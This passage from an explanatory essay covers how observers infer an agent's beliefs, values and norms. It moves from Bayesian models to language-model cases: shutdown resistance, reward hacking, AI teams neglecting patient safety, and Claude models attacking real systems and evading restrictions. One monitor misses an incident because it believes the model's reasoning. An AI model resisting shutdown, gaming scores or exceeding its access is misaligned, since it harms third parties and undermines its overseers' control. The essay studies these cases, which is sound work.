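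The student's detour lets observers separate his beliefs from his desires. If he had gone straight to the Korean truck, he might have liked Korean food best, or he might have preferred Mexican food but doubted that the Mexican truck was there. The participants' and the model's inferences were both weaker in that case. Similarly, Robin would learn more from the gift to Peter if he had seen Little John look into Peter's larder first, because an agent that takes the trouble to check a fact probably cares about it.

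The second experiment suggests that observers who know what an agent wants can also use the method to learn about the world from what the agent does. If Robin is confident that Little John gives only to the poor, the gift to Peter is evidence that Peter has lost his money, and Robin should perhaps revise his own beliefs before he condemns anyone.

These correlations measure agreement with human observers, not accuracy, because the student was a triangle on a screen and had no real beliefs to check the judgments against. The model assumes that a meal from a given truck is worth the same wherever the truck is parked, which rules out the kind of preferences that made Cora look like Ada. Baker and colleagues left five scenarios out of the analysis because the student's path did not fit a rational agent, so the results provide little evidence about how well people interpret mistakes.

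### Three explanations of a gift

The same calculation can be done by hand for a moral case. Little John gives to Peter, who is rich, and Robin considers three explanations:

- **Misreading:** Little John thinks Peter is poor. This is a difference in situation assessment.
- **Generosity:** he thinks it good to give to anyone, rich or poor. This is a difference in the theory of the good.
- **Favouritism:** he favours a friend against his own rules, which is a breach of his own standard.

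Robin starts with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. All three explanations predict the gift equally well, so seeing it changes nothing.

Robin then makes it clear to Little John that Peter is wealthy, and Little John gives to Peter again. An agent that had merely misread the situation would probably have stopped, so Robin puts the likelihood of this second gift at 0.1 under misreading and 0.8 under each of the other two explanations. Multiplying these by the earlier probabilities gives 0.05, 0.24 and 0.16. Dividing each by their sum, 0.45, gives updated probabilities of 0.11, 0.53 and 0.36.

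Finally, Little John gives to a stranger he knows is rich. Favouritism doesn't predict this, since the stranger isn't his friend, so the likelihoods are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1.

| After Robin sees | Misreading | Generosity | Favouritism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| The first gift to Peter | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| A gift to Peter, whose wealth is now plain | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
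| A gift to a rich stranger | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.08 |

Robin first thought a mistake was the most likely explanation, but after three more gifts he is fairly sure that he and Little John disagree about what is good.

### Choosing what to watch

The number of gifts matters less than who receives them. If Little John kept giving to Peter for years, misreading would become ever less likely, but generosity and favouritism would stay in the ratio of 3 to 2, so Robin's probabilities for them would settle at 0.6 and 0.4.

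Suppose Robin has seen the second gift and can arrange one more observation. If he had to name the cause now, he would choose generosity, with a 0.53 chance of being right. Watching Little John with Peter again would not improve that chance, because Robin would make the same guess whatever Little John did. Watching him with the rich stranger would raise it to 0.75. If Little John gives, generosity is by far the most likely explanation, and if he keeps his money, the probability of favouritism rises to 0.61. Robin should look for situations in which his leading explanations predict different acts.

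*Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) builds this idea into a learning program that chooses the environments in which it observes an agent. In earlier research on observing an agent in several environments, the learner could not choose them. The choice matters most when a human expert provides the demonstrations, because the expert's time is expensive.

Even well-chosen observations only move probability between the explanations Robin has listed. Suppose Little John gives to rich people because he hopes for favours in return. That motive predicts both later gifts just as well as generosity does, so if Robin had initially considered it a third as probable as generosity, it would still be a third as probable after he saw them. To tell the two apart, Robin would need to see Little John with someone who could never return a favour, and he won't think of arranging that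 unless the explanation has occurred to him.

### Learning the norms of a group

Little John may be acting on his own values, or he may be following a norm that his companions share, in which case Robin can learn about it from all of them. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, propose that people reason this way, explaining what someone does by that person's own desires together with norms that apply to everyone present.

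In one study, 200 American participants read a story in which a customer finishes a meal and leaves the tray on the table. Participants then thought it less likely that a norm required people to return their trays. If another customer asked the first to take the tray back, they thought the norm more likely again. So a violation can be evidence for a norm if somebody objects to it.

The experiment gives mixed evidence about how people reach these conclusions. In the tray story, models that combined norms and desires had correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 with people's judgements, but a model with desires alone also reached 0.94. The participants' predictions are better evidence. They expected a norm to make Bailey more likely to return the tray, whether or not Bailey wanted to.

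### Telling a violation from the absence of a norm

*A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification*, by Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues, presents an algorithm that similarly uses objections as evidence. As agents travel through a network of locations, the algorithm uses the routes they choose and any sanctions that follow to update the odds that each possible norm exists, compared with there being no norms at all.

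Suppose travellers can get from a to d through either b or c, and the possible norm forbids b. In most of the paper's experiments, 99% of agents comply and the rest choose freely among all the routes. Others notice 99% of violations and sanction 99% of those they notice. There is also a 1% chance at each step that someone punishes a traveller for an unrelated reason. The algorithm's formulas then multiply the odds of the norm by these amounts:

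| Observation | Effect of the route | Effect of the reaction | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes through c, no sanction | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Goes through b, no sanction | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| Goes through b, sanctioned | 0.01 | 98 | 0.98 |

An unpunished trip through b nearly rules the norm out. A punished trip leaves the odds that the norm exists almost unchanged, because the sanction is strong evidence for the norm but the trip itself is strong evidence against it in a society where nearly everyone complies. If 30% of agents ignored norms, the trip would be weaker evidence against the norm, and a punished one would multiply the odds by about 29. The observer therefore needs some idea of how often agents in the society obey norms before it can interpret a violation.

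The test of the algorithm used a random network of 35 locations with seven norms. After 20 observations in a society with 1% violations, 65% of the learner's own plans complied with the norms, and it recognised 96% of the permissible plans as permissible. When every agent ignored the norms and the learner could infer them only from sanctions, the figures were 57% and 74%.

Two earlier methods were by then rejecting nearly every permissible plan. One looks for sanctions. *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (Oren and Meneguzzi, 2020) describes the other, which looks at what compliant agents do and avoid. According to a more recent overview, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), this second method handles violations by counting them and setting a threshold. The setup of the comparison somewhat favours the Bayesian algorithm, because the norms came from its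 own formal language and the simulated agents chose their routes by exactly the procedure it assumes.

### Learning norms without sanctions

*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Tan, 2024) uses no sanctions. Its agents live in a simulated orchard and eat apples that grow back more slowly as a nearby river gets dirty. Prohibitions forbid acts such as taking apples from someone else's territory. Obligations require an agent to achieve something by a deadline, such as a cleaner having to clean the river within 20 steps once it is more than 30% polluted.

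The learner assumes that everyone else knows the norms and mostly follows them while otherwise pursuing their own interests. If an agent walks past ripe apples in a neighbour's territory, that is therefore evidence of a norm, because taking them would have benefited the agent. For each of 68 possible norms, the learner works out how agents would plan if that norm alone were in force. It then raises or lowers its estimate of the norm's probability depending on how well the plan predicts what they do.

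The learner watched three experienced agents that followed five norms. It learned most of the norms within 300 steps, whereas methods that learn habits by trial and error have needed millions of steps. By the end it had found 83% of the real norms on average, but only 32% of the norms it was confident about were real.

Oldenburg and Tan traced some of these errors to how the learner interpreted compliance and failure. One norm obliged the farmer to pay the cleaner in apples, but the farmer had to chase the cleaner to do so and often failed. The learner put the probability that this norm existed at only 0.4, because it often mistook failure to meet a difficult norm for the absence of one. The learner also inferred prohibitions that did not exist. The cleaners never let the river become more than 55% dirty, so nobody moved about when it was dirtier than that, and the learner concluded that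 doing so was forbidden. Oldenburg and Tan call such cases "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions".

A judge can make both errors about a single agent. Little John may rarely give to Paul because Paul lives a day's walk away, and he may never have robbed the Bishop because the Bishop never comes through the forest. Robin should check whether Little John had the opportunity to do either, and whether he tried. A farmer who runs after the cleaner with an armful of apples evidently thinks he owes the cleaner those apples, even if he never catches up.

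Conformity can also rest on mistaken beliefs about what others expect. In another experiment, three learners entered the orchard when it had no established norms. Each tried out norms and treated the others' behaviour as evidence of what the norms were. They converged on a shared set, much of which served no purpose. An observer who saw them all comply might think they valued these norms, when each was only doing what it thought the others required.

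### Norms that depend on the context

The observer also has to know which situation a norm applies to. *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts* (Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle) gives each norm a context and an interval between 0 and 1. The lower end measures the evidence for the norm, and the upper end falls as evidence against it accumulates. An observer with no evidence starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and narrows it as evidence comes in.

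In one simulation, two agents walk from a library into a boardroom and learn what people may do in each. One always knows which room it is in, while the other is unsure at the threshold and counts what it learns there towards both rooms. In the human data, 42% of people thought talking was permitted in the library, and everyone thought it was permitted in the boardroom. The first agent's interval for talking in the library was 0.27 to 0.64, which contains the human figure. The second agent's was narrower, 0.57 to 0.78, but excludes it. Although both agents saw the same evidence, they would judge someone talking in the library differently, because one had been unsure where the library ended.

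In Sarathy and colleagues' test, the agents learned from people's answers about whether an act was permitted, not from observed conduct. Where the paper discusses conduct, it treats it as endorsement, so someone who is quiet in the library endorses the norm of quiet. By that reasoning, someone who shouts endorses shouting, and the method can give rule-breakers less weight only if that weighting is supplied in advance.

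### How language models learn unfamiliar norms

Language models have trouble learning norms from other agents' conduct. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) placed models as newcomers in simulated cafés, shops and similar settings, each governed by a hidden and deliberately arbitrary norm. A newcomer had 200 steps to learn the norm from what others did and from a red cross that appeared over anyone who broke it. It then had to complete new tasks without ever breaking the norm. The strongest of the seven models tested, Claude Opus 5, succeeded in 55.3% of trials. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 44.0%, or 90.7% when the researchers told it the norm, so its main difficulty was finding out the norm.

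The models' beliefs about the norm improved most after their own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all after they saw others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents must keep their distance from members of other groups. It saw others break this supposed rule 173 times without penalty, but gave up the belief only when it was penalised for one of its own moves. Human participants said they relied mainly on watching others, or equally on others and on their own mistakes. A judge that learned as the models did would be slow to notice that a community permits something the judge had assumed was wrong.

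### Mistakes that look like values

Inverse planning can go badly wrong if the agent is irrational in a way the observer doesn't expect. *Human irrationality* (2021) compares observers that know what kind of irrationality an agent has with observers that always assume the noisy rationality described above. Assuming the wrong kind of irrationality harmed the observers' inferences far more than the irrationality itself did. In one example, an agent walks to a reward at the bottom of a grid because it plans only a few steps ahead and doesn't notice a larger one at the top. An observer who assumes it considered both concludes that it values the bottom reward about as much as the top one.

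Little John could make the same mistake with alms. He gives all his money to the first beggar on the road and has none left for the starving family at the end of it. Robin may conclude that Little John cares little about the family, when Little John only failed to think ahead.

Robin's conclusions also depend on how reliable he thinks Little John's choices are. If he halves β in the example of the three gifts, the likelihoods of 0.8 and 0.1 become about 0.67 and 0.25. The probability of generosity after the same gifts is then 0.67 rather than 0.90.

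*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) tries to avoid such errors by inferring preferences together with false beliefs and biases, such as giving too much weight to immediate rewards. Inferring them together makes the observer less likely to mistake a weakness for a value, but it also leaves more explanations possible, and sometimes the model can't distinguish between them. Any list of biases will also be incomplete. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) argues that human behaviour is too complex for any realistic model to describe without error.

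An observer who only wants to imitate an expert can tolerate such errors, as *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) points out, but a judge can't. Baker and colleagues suggest that people often overestimate how rational others are, which may make human judges especially prone to error here. If so, they will tend to mistake bad planning for bad values.

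### Friar Tuck's broader rule

Friar Tuck's record of compliance can't show whether he objects to all stealing or, like Little John, only to stealing from the poor. An observer who models Tuck's choices can learn more by looking at the opportunities to steal that he passes up.

Suppose a man with only the narrow rule would rob a rich traveller three times in ten. If Tuck lets ten rich travellers go by, the probability of that record is about 0.03 under the narrow rule and 1 under the broad one, so it multiplies the odds of the broad rule by about 35. But if a friar with simple tastes would rob a rich traveller only one time in twenty under the narrow rule, the same record multiplies the odds by just 1.7. Little John can infer Tuck's rule from this restraint only if he knows that Tuck was tempted and realised the travellers were rich.

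Tuck's reactions to other people may reveal more. If he scolds Little John for robbing a rich man, he probably holds the broader rule, even if he also has little interest in money. Little John will never see Tuck break the narrow rule, so he could approve of Tuck for years without discovering that Tuck disapproves of him.

### Agents that know someone is watching

The food-truck model assumes that the student isn't thinking about his observers, but Little John may well be thinking about Robin. If he suspects that the rich stranger is a test, he may keep his money whatever his values are. The refusal is then equally likely under all three explanations, so it shouldn't change Robin's probabilities. If Robin doesn't realise this and uses his old likelihoods, he will raise the probability of favouritism from 0.36 to 0.61 and may accuse a generous man of breaking his own rules.

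Robin could allow for this by modelling what Little John thinks Robin is looking for. Baker and colleagues mention a general framework in which agents model each other at several levels, but each level adds more unknowns about what one agent thinks the other thinks. Robin might do better to look at gifts Little John made before he had any reason to think Robin was watching, even if Robin would have chosen different recipients.

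## Finding the cause when the agent is a language model

The program behind Little John stores his beliefs, his moral rules and a ranked list of principles, even if Robin cannot see them. A language model has no such list. It produces text by calculating with billions of numbers set during training, none of which is an entry for "generosity". Its developer may have published the principles it was supposed to learn, but the model may have learned something else.

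In other ways, judging a language model is easier. A researcher can restart a model from any point in a recorded session, change one sentence and see what it does next, and can repeat this hundreds of times. Robin can't send Little John back to the morning of the gift and change one fact. Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, which is called a chain of thought. Since 2025, researchers have used both these reruns and chains of thought to test particular explanations of bad conduct.

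### Instructions that leave a priority open

In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies risky behaviour in AI systems, reported on an experiment in which models working through a series of simple maths problems were warned that asking for the next one would shut down their machine. Some models got around the shutdown and carried on, sometimes even when they had been told to allow it. The user had given conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to accept the shutdown, and may not have made clear which came first. So the behaviour may not come from a wish to survive, even though it looks like it does.

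Researchers at Google DeepMind rebuilt the experiment and varied the wording, running Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times on each version. They counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately took the step that led to the shutdown, so a model that looked around first and then complied counted as a failure.

| What the instructions said about shutdown | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance | 7% |
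| Comply if a shutdown message appears | 84% |
| Complying takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shut down once the problems are finished | 100% |

The clearer wording also ended the behaviour in two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, over 500 runs. A true failure rate of up to about 0.3% could still produce no failures in 1,000 runs, and the researchers accept that resistance might return in a different setting.

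The last two rows are the best evidence against a survival drive. A model with such a drive should have resisted most when it faced replacement, and finishing its maths should not have made it any more likely to comply with shutdown. The written reasoning also suggests confusion. In 89% of the cases where Gemini failed to comply despite the advance instruction, its reasoning included doubt about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge.

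However, clearer wording also makes an instruction more forceful, so a model that had understood all along but obeyed only firm orders would produce the same results. One critic argued that the original instruction was hardly ambiguous, since somebody told to let a person take their pen during a quiz would not hide the pen. One of the researchers replied that an escape room is a better comparison, because a voice announcing that the game will end if you take the key sounds like part of the game.

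Another critic accepted the results but disputed the explanation. The model may have worked out that staying on would help it finish, but given more weight to an explicit instruction. If so, the same reasoning could cause trouble wherever nobody has written a rule against it. The rewording experiment can't rule this out, because it shows only that any preference these models have for staying on is weaker than their tendency to follow a clear instruction.

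In Palisade's own tests, its clearer instructions reduced the interference but didn't always end it, and the DeepMind researchers also found Palisade's wording less effective than theirs. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, which covers more than 100,000 trials of thirteen models, reports that models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, where a developer puts standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. So if a model misbehaves after one apparently clear instruction, a judge can't yet rule out a misunderstanding.

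### Cheating that the model can recognise

Rewording had much less effect on a different kind of misconduct. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, describes models that got high scores on programming and research tasks by exploiting the scoring system. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program, but it instead wrote code that found and returned the answer the scorer had already computed.

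Older cases of this behaviour, known as reward hacking, had an innocent explanation. A program that played a boat-racing game had no general knowledge of racing, so it couldn't know that its designers would object to its tactics. But when METR asked o3 whether its plan for the fast program adhered to the user's intention, o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. On some other tasks, o3 reliably answered that its conduct was what the user wanted, so the same outward behaviour in the same model may have had different causes.

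METR also added instructions to one of the tasks and ran each version 20 times. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reproduces some of the results. o3 planned to cheat in 16 of 20 runs with the original prompt, and in 19 of 20 when told to use only methods the designer likely intended. The difference could easily be chance, but the instruction clearly didn't solve the problem. In another version, the task was supposed to help scientists with research that had real consequences, and o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 runs. METR notes that this scenario was contrived and that o3 might behave differently if it took the stakes to be real.

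The ten answers of "no" show that o3 could recognise the conflict with the user's wishes when asked, but not that this knowledge played any part while it was writing the code. They also concern the user's standard, so they don't show that o3 breached its own. Models disavow cheating when asked, which suggests that they hold a rule against it, but a model would behave the same way if training, which rewarded high scores, had taught it to value scores above all and it had separately learned to disapprove of cheating in conversation. This is the problem Armstrong and Mindermann described, and the model's answers are part of the behaviour to be explained.

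METR found some cases hard to classify. On one task, models often tried to read an answer file that did not exist. METR counted this as cheating, although the attempts could not succeed. On another task, models used operations that the instructions prohibited. METR left that task out because it couldn't tell whether the models had forgotten the rule or were breaking it to raise their scores.

### Safe alone, unsafe in a team

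A model can also behave worse because of how its work is organised. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same task to a single agent and to a team of nine agents, all running on the same model. In the team, a project manager split the task into eight parts and assigned each to a different programmer.

One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings. In a test set of 100 patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27. Treating those 27 and discharging everyone else would bring the average cost to $1,445.

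Teams gave up more safety than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to somebody else. They had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the complete program on real data, noticed harm to patients, or tried to fix it. They then estimated how much safer single agents would be than teams if both showed these behaviours equally often.

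| Behaviours held equal | Single agent's advantage in cases caught |
|---|---|
| None | 24.1 points |
| Testing | 18.4 points |
| Testing and noticing harm | 16.8 points |
| Testing, noticing harm and trying to fix it | 3.9 points |

The three behaviours together account for 84% of the gap. Nearly two-thirds of the reduction comes at the last step, so the teams seem to have failed mainly by doing too little about the harm they found. But trying to fix a dangerous program is already close to making it safer, so this step was likely to explain much of the gap anyway. Also, nobody assigned the agents to test or not to test, so something else about teamwork may have affected both their behaviour and the result.

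The interventions are stronger evidence because the researchers assigned them. Mutual review did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Making one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system helped on several models. The most reliable remedy combined this with a written safety specification from the manager. The specification barely changed how often agents tested the program or noticed harm, so it probably worked by making them more cautious in their own parts of the work.

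Teams also did worse in a second task, building a news recommender that balanced views against misinformation. The gap was 12 to 17 points for four of the models and 3 for Mythos Preview. Diffusion of responsibility explained less of this gap than in the first task, and the three behaviours consistently explained part of it only for Opus 4.7. All the models were Anthropic's.

A judge who looked only at the sepsis program might conclude that Mythos Preview cares little about patients. But the same model cared much more, or at least acted as if it did, when it did the whole job alone. A judge who looked only at one programmer on the team might find nothing wrong, because that agent did its assigned part and agents that exceed their assignments can also cause harm. To find the cause, either judge would have to compare the team with the model working alone.

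### Specifications that judges read differently

So far the standard has been fairly clear. Users do not want rigged scores, and hospitals do not want to miss sepsis. For much of what language models do, the closest thing to a written standard is a model specification, a developer's document describing how its models should behave. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for requests that such documents do not settle.

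"Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models" tested twelve models from four companies on requests that set two values against each other. Language models wrote the requests, using pairs drawn from a list of 3,307 values. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how far it favoured each value, and the spread of the scores measured disagreement. Of more than 300,000 requests, over 70,000 produced substantial disagreement among most of the models.

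Models from different companies may disagree only because the companies want different things. A more telling test used five models that OpenAI trained to follow the same specification. Three judges, Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each read the specification and decided whether the models' answers complied. By the judges' majority vote, all five models failed on 1.1% of random requests and on 5.1% of requests where the five had disagreed strongly.

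If five different answers all break the rules, the rules may be at fault. Zhang and colleagues found requests on which the specification's principles contradict each other. For instance, refusing a request for risky information may violate the principle of assuming the best intentions, while answering it may violate a safety rule. We then learn little about the model from a verdict of "non-compliant", because it had no compliant option. In Cointe's terms, the specification gives the principles but doesn't rank them.

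The judges also disagreed with one another. Of 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% as problematic, Gemini 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Claude and o3 reached the same verdict 67.5% of the time. Two judges flagging at random at those rates would agree about half the time, so Claude and o3 did better than chance, but not by much. Among requests with the highest disagreement, all five models failed on 9.7% by majority vote, but on 49.4% if a flag from any one judge counted as a failure.

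One such split arose when a user asked a model for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one. Judging the answer against the same specification, o3 found it compliant because everything in it was true, while Claude 4 Sonnet found it non-compliant because leaving out well-established theories sacrifices accuracy. The judges agreed on what the model had done and what the specification said, but disagreed on whether a rule about accuracy covers omissions.

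Each judge was sometimes the stricter one. For example, when a model explained how a bank might assess loans, Claude accepted the answer, but o3 objected that it lacked a disclaimer about financial advice. Zhang and colleagues checked such cases and attribute most of them to differences in interpretation rather than oversights. A developer that relied on a single judge could therefore mistake the judge's interpretation of the specification for misconduct by the model, and training the model on those verdicts would teach it that interpretation.

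### Ape language and scheming models

Some researchers doubt that experiments on misbehaving models support the explanations given for the misbehavior. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) examines claims that models scheme, meaning that they covertly and strategically pursue goals their developers don't share. The paper compares these claims to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language.

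Those attempts looked successful at first. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace, who had hoped to prove that his own chimpanzee, Nim, could use language, went through hours of video and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs. Nim's longest "sentence" was sixteen signs long, and in it he begged repeatedly for an orange.

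Summerfield and colleagues argue that researchers studying scheming make similar mistakes. These researchers rely on striking anecdotes, often omit control conditions, rarely state what would count as evidence, and describe models as wanting and believing things when the results do not justify it. In one study of cheating at chess, for example, researchers counted some unexpected moves as attempts to confuse the opponent, though they may just have been bad moves. In other studies, researchers gave a model two conflicting goals and treated its wavering as resistance to shutdown. A model might waver in the same way over which of two desserts to recommend, so wavering alone does not show that it is resisting shutdown.

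The dessert test is a good suggestion because it would keep the conflict but remove the sinister setting. The DeepMind researchers instead kept the shutdown and removed the conflict. Both comparisons can distinguish between explanations that would all fit a single alarming transcript.

One researcher who had worked on several of the criticised studies agreed that controls are essential for claims about how a model tends to behave. He thought controls matter less when the aim is to find failures in a safety process, because one counterexample refutes the claim that a model always follows its rules. This seems right, and a single transcript can show that a model broke a rule, but explaining why it did so usually requires a comparison.

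He rejected the complaint about language. Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor who can play a gangster without being one. He replied that if models play characters with beliefs and desires, then words for beliefs and desires describe those characters accurately, and users deal with the character a model plays by default. Another commentator added that deception can't be defined without such words, since a deceiver tries to make someone believe something the deceiver does not. Summerfield and colleagues accept that mental terms are sometimes reasonable, but for deception they ask for evidence that the model kept an accurate picture of the facts while giving out a false one.

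Summerfield and colleagues consider a model's chain of thought suggestive evidence but warn against reading it literally. They cite an experiment in which researchers gave models a hint to the right answer. The hint often changed the answer, but the models mentioned relying on it in only 20–30% of cases. Failing to mention the hint is not necessarily concealment, because the written reasoning may not be a full record of how the model reached its answer.

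### One developer's changing diagnosis

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet. In their chains of thought, the models kept calling the internet a simulation, so Anthropic concluded that they had believed it was one and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. By the end of August, the company also blamed "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*.

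In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment and withdrew its earlier claim about what Claude believed. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository, and fifteen outside systems installed it. Anthropic's researchers examined the case in four ways.

They first compared the chain of thought with the evidence. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown each piece of evidence on its own, judged that 79% of the pieces probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised such evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. The model could therefore read the evidence correctly, but something about the session led it to a different reading. Someone judging from the chain of thought alone would have concluded that the model had made an honest mistake.

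Next, the researchers paused the recording at many points and asked the model whether it might be causing real harm. It often acknowledged the possibility around the time it committed to its plan, but much less often later. It acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time normally and 27% when the question promised that the operators would not see the reply. When it admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in 7%. Some of these answers contradict others, so they can't all be honest reports of what it believed. The questioning alone doesn't show which of them, if any, are honest.

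The third method was to edit the record and let the model continue. At the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, the researchers added stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of runs in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead about 45% of the time, as often as before. When the researchers inserted a line stating that the target was a live host on the public internet, the model never continued by the original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

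Added doubt did not make Mythos 5 more cautious, as it should have if an honest mistake were the whole explanation. But the model did stop when it was certain of harm, which suggests it was not indifferent to it. It acted like someone who suspects that a gun is loaded and fires anyway, but puts it down on seeing the bullet. Anthropic describes this as recklessness, along with a bias towards reading evidence in whatever way allows the task to continue. We can't tell from the experiment how likely the model thought real harm was. It may have given harm little weight, or its written doubts may have had little to do with whatever guided its actions. The same problem arose with Ada and Cora on their walk past the bench.

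The fourth method was interpretability, which looks for meaning in a model's internal activity. One tool turned that activity into a paragraph of description, and another measured how closely it resembled the activity that usually precedes a given word. Together they gave weak evidence that Mythos 5 was sometimes less sure than it sounded. In principle, interpretability could reveal a belief that the model never writes down. For now, the first tool's descriptions can contain made-up details and the second tool only scores single words, so Anthropic treats agreement between them as meaningful but hard to interpret.

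Anthropic still trusts chains of thought and answers to questions the most, because researchers have the most experience with them. This is a little surprising, since the chain of thought misled the company in July. The edited transcripts also have a weakness, because the model may already have been misbehaving in the session they start from and may simply continue. But researchers can use them to test whether a supposed cause affects the model's behavior, which they can't do by reading its reasoning or questioning it.

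The same methods gave different results for the other models. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company but assumed the exercise permitted this, partly because the company shared a name with the fictional target. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often, so its main mistake was about permission. An internal research model tested whether the internet was real, came to the wrong conclusion, and stopped once it realised its error. But it kept attacking in most of the reruns, which counts against calling this an honest mistake. All three models attacked outside systems, and a judge who had only a list of their acts could not have told them apart.

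An AI judge can also accept a bad explanation. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads chains of thought for signs of sabotage or serious recklessness. It missed the Mythos 5 incident because it was convinced by the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. In effect, the monitor made a situation-aware judgement, adopting the agent's stated beliefs and then finding its conduct acceptable. Monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour. They can stop a model from leaving its test environment whatever its reason for trying.

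Anthropic was judging its own product and had an interest in the answer. It released the Mythos 5 transcript and agreed to give METR access for an independent investigation, so others can check the diagnosis. They have less evidence for checking the milder cases it disclosed a month later. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts these into four categories: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, working around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool. Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations involved and some details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

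These categories describe what Claude did, and the behavior in each could have several causes. A model that gets around a fee may not have understood that the fee applied to it, may have thought its task mattered more, or may have known it should stop and continued anyway. The developer can rerun the session with the fee explained more clearly to find out which cause is most likely, but the website's owner has only a record of the visit.

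## Whose standard decides that a wrong was done

Suppose Little John burns down the house of a miller who betrayed the band to the Sheriff, and the miller's children lose their home. Robin is appalled. He questions Little John, watches him, and re-judges the act with each combination of Little John's beliefs and principles. He finds that they agree on every fact, including that the children had no part in the betrayal. But Little John believes that a traitor's whole family should be punished for his treason, and Robin believes that nobody should suffer for what a relative did.

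Robin now knows where he and Little John differ, but he can't tell from that who is at fault. His fully informed verdict is "ethical" because the burning follows from Little John's standard, but his blind verdict is "unethical" because it conflicts with his own. Each verdict is correct about the standard it uses. Boissier and colleagues say that when one agent evaluates another's ethics in their model, the result compares the two agents and is not an absolute mark. To find fault, Robin also needs a view about which standard counts, and he won't get one from more evidence about Little John's values.

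### Judging by the agent's standard

One option is to judge people by the norms of their own community, a view the philosopher David Lyons discussed in 1976 as agent's-group relativism. MIT OpenCourseWare's *My Notes on Lyons, "Ethical Relativism and the Problem of Incoherence"* explain that, on this view, an act is right exactly when it fits the norms of the agent's group. Whether Little John did right then depends on whether his band accepts that a traitor's family should be punished. If he alone believes it, he did wrong, however sincere he was.

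The view seems to avoid contradiction because only one group's norms apply to each act, but Lyons points out that this fails when an agent belongs to several groups. Little John is an outlaw, a villager and a Christian, and the three groups may disagree about the burning. A relativist could reply that his membership of the band counts when he acts on the band's business, but the groups may also disagree about which membership counts.

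The view also implies that anyone who opposes their own group's cruelty is mistaken. Relativists can reply that a reformer may appeal to the group's other norms. For example, a reformer in the band could point out that it already protects the poor, and that the miller's children are now poor. This reply works only if the group has such a norm.

Harman (1978), in *What Is Moral Relativism?*, defends a more careful version of relativism, on which two people can be subject to different moral demands even when no more basic demand that applies to both explains the difference. Jack owing George ten dollars when Mary doesn't is not an example, because both are subject to the demand that people pay their debts.

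Harman considers the objection that something must explain why a demand applies to one person and not another. If the explanation is that only one of them accepts the demand, then everyone seems to be subject to a universal demand to act on the principles they accept. A relativist could answer that an explanation need not be a further demand. A chess player has to move her bishop diagonally because she is playing chess, and no higher rule of games is needed to explain this. The comparison is less convincing when an act harms people who never agreed to take part, such as the miller's children.

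### Reasons that the agent could share

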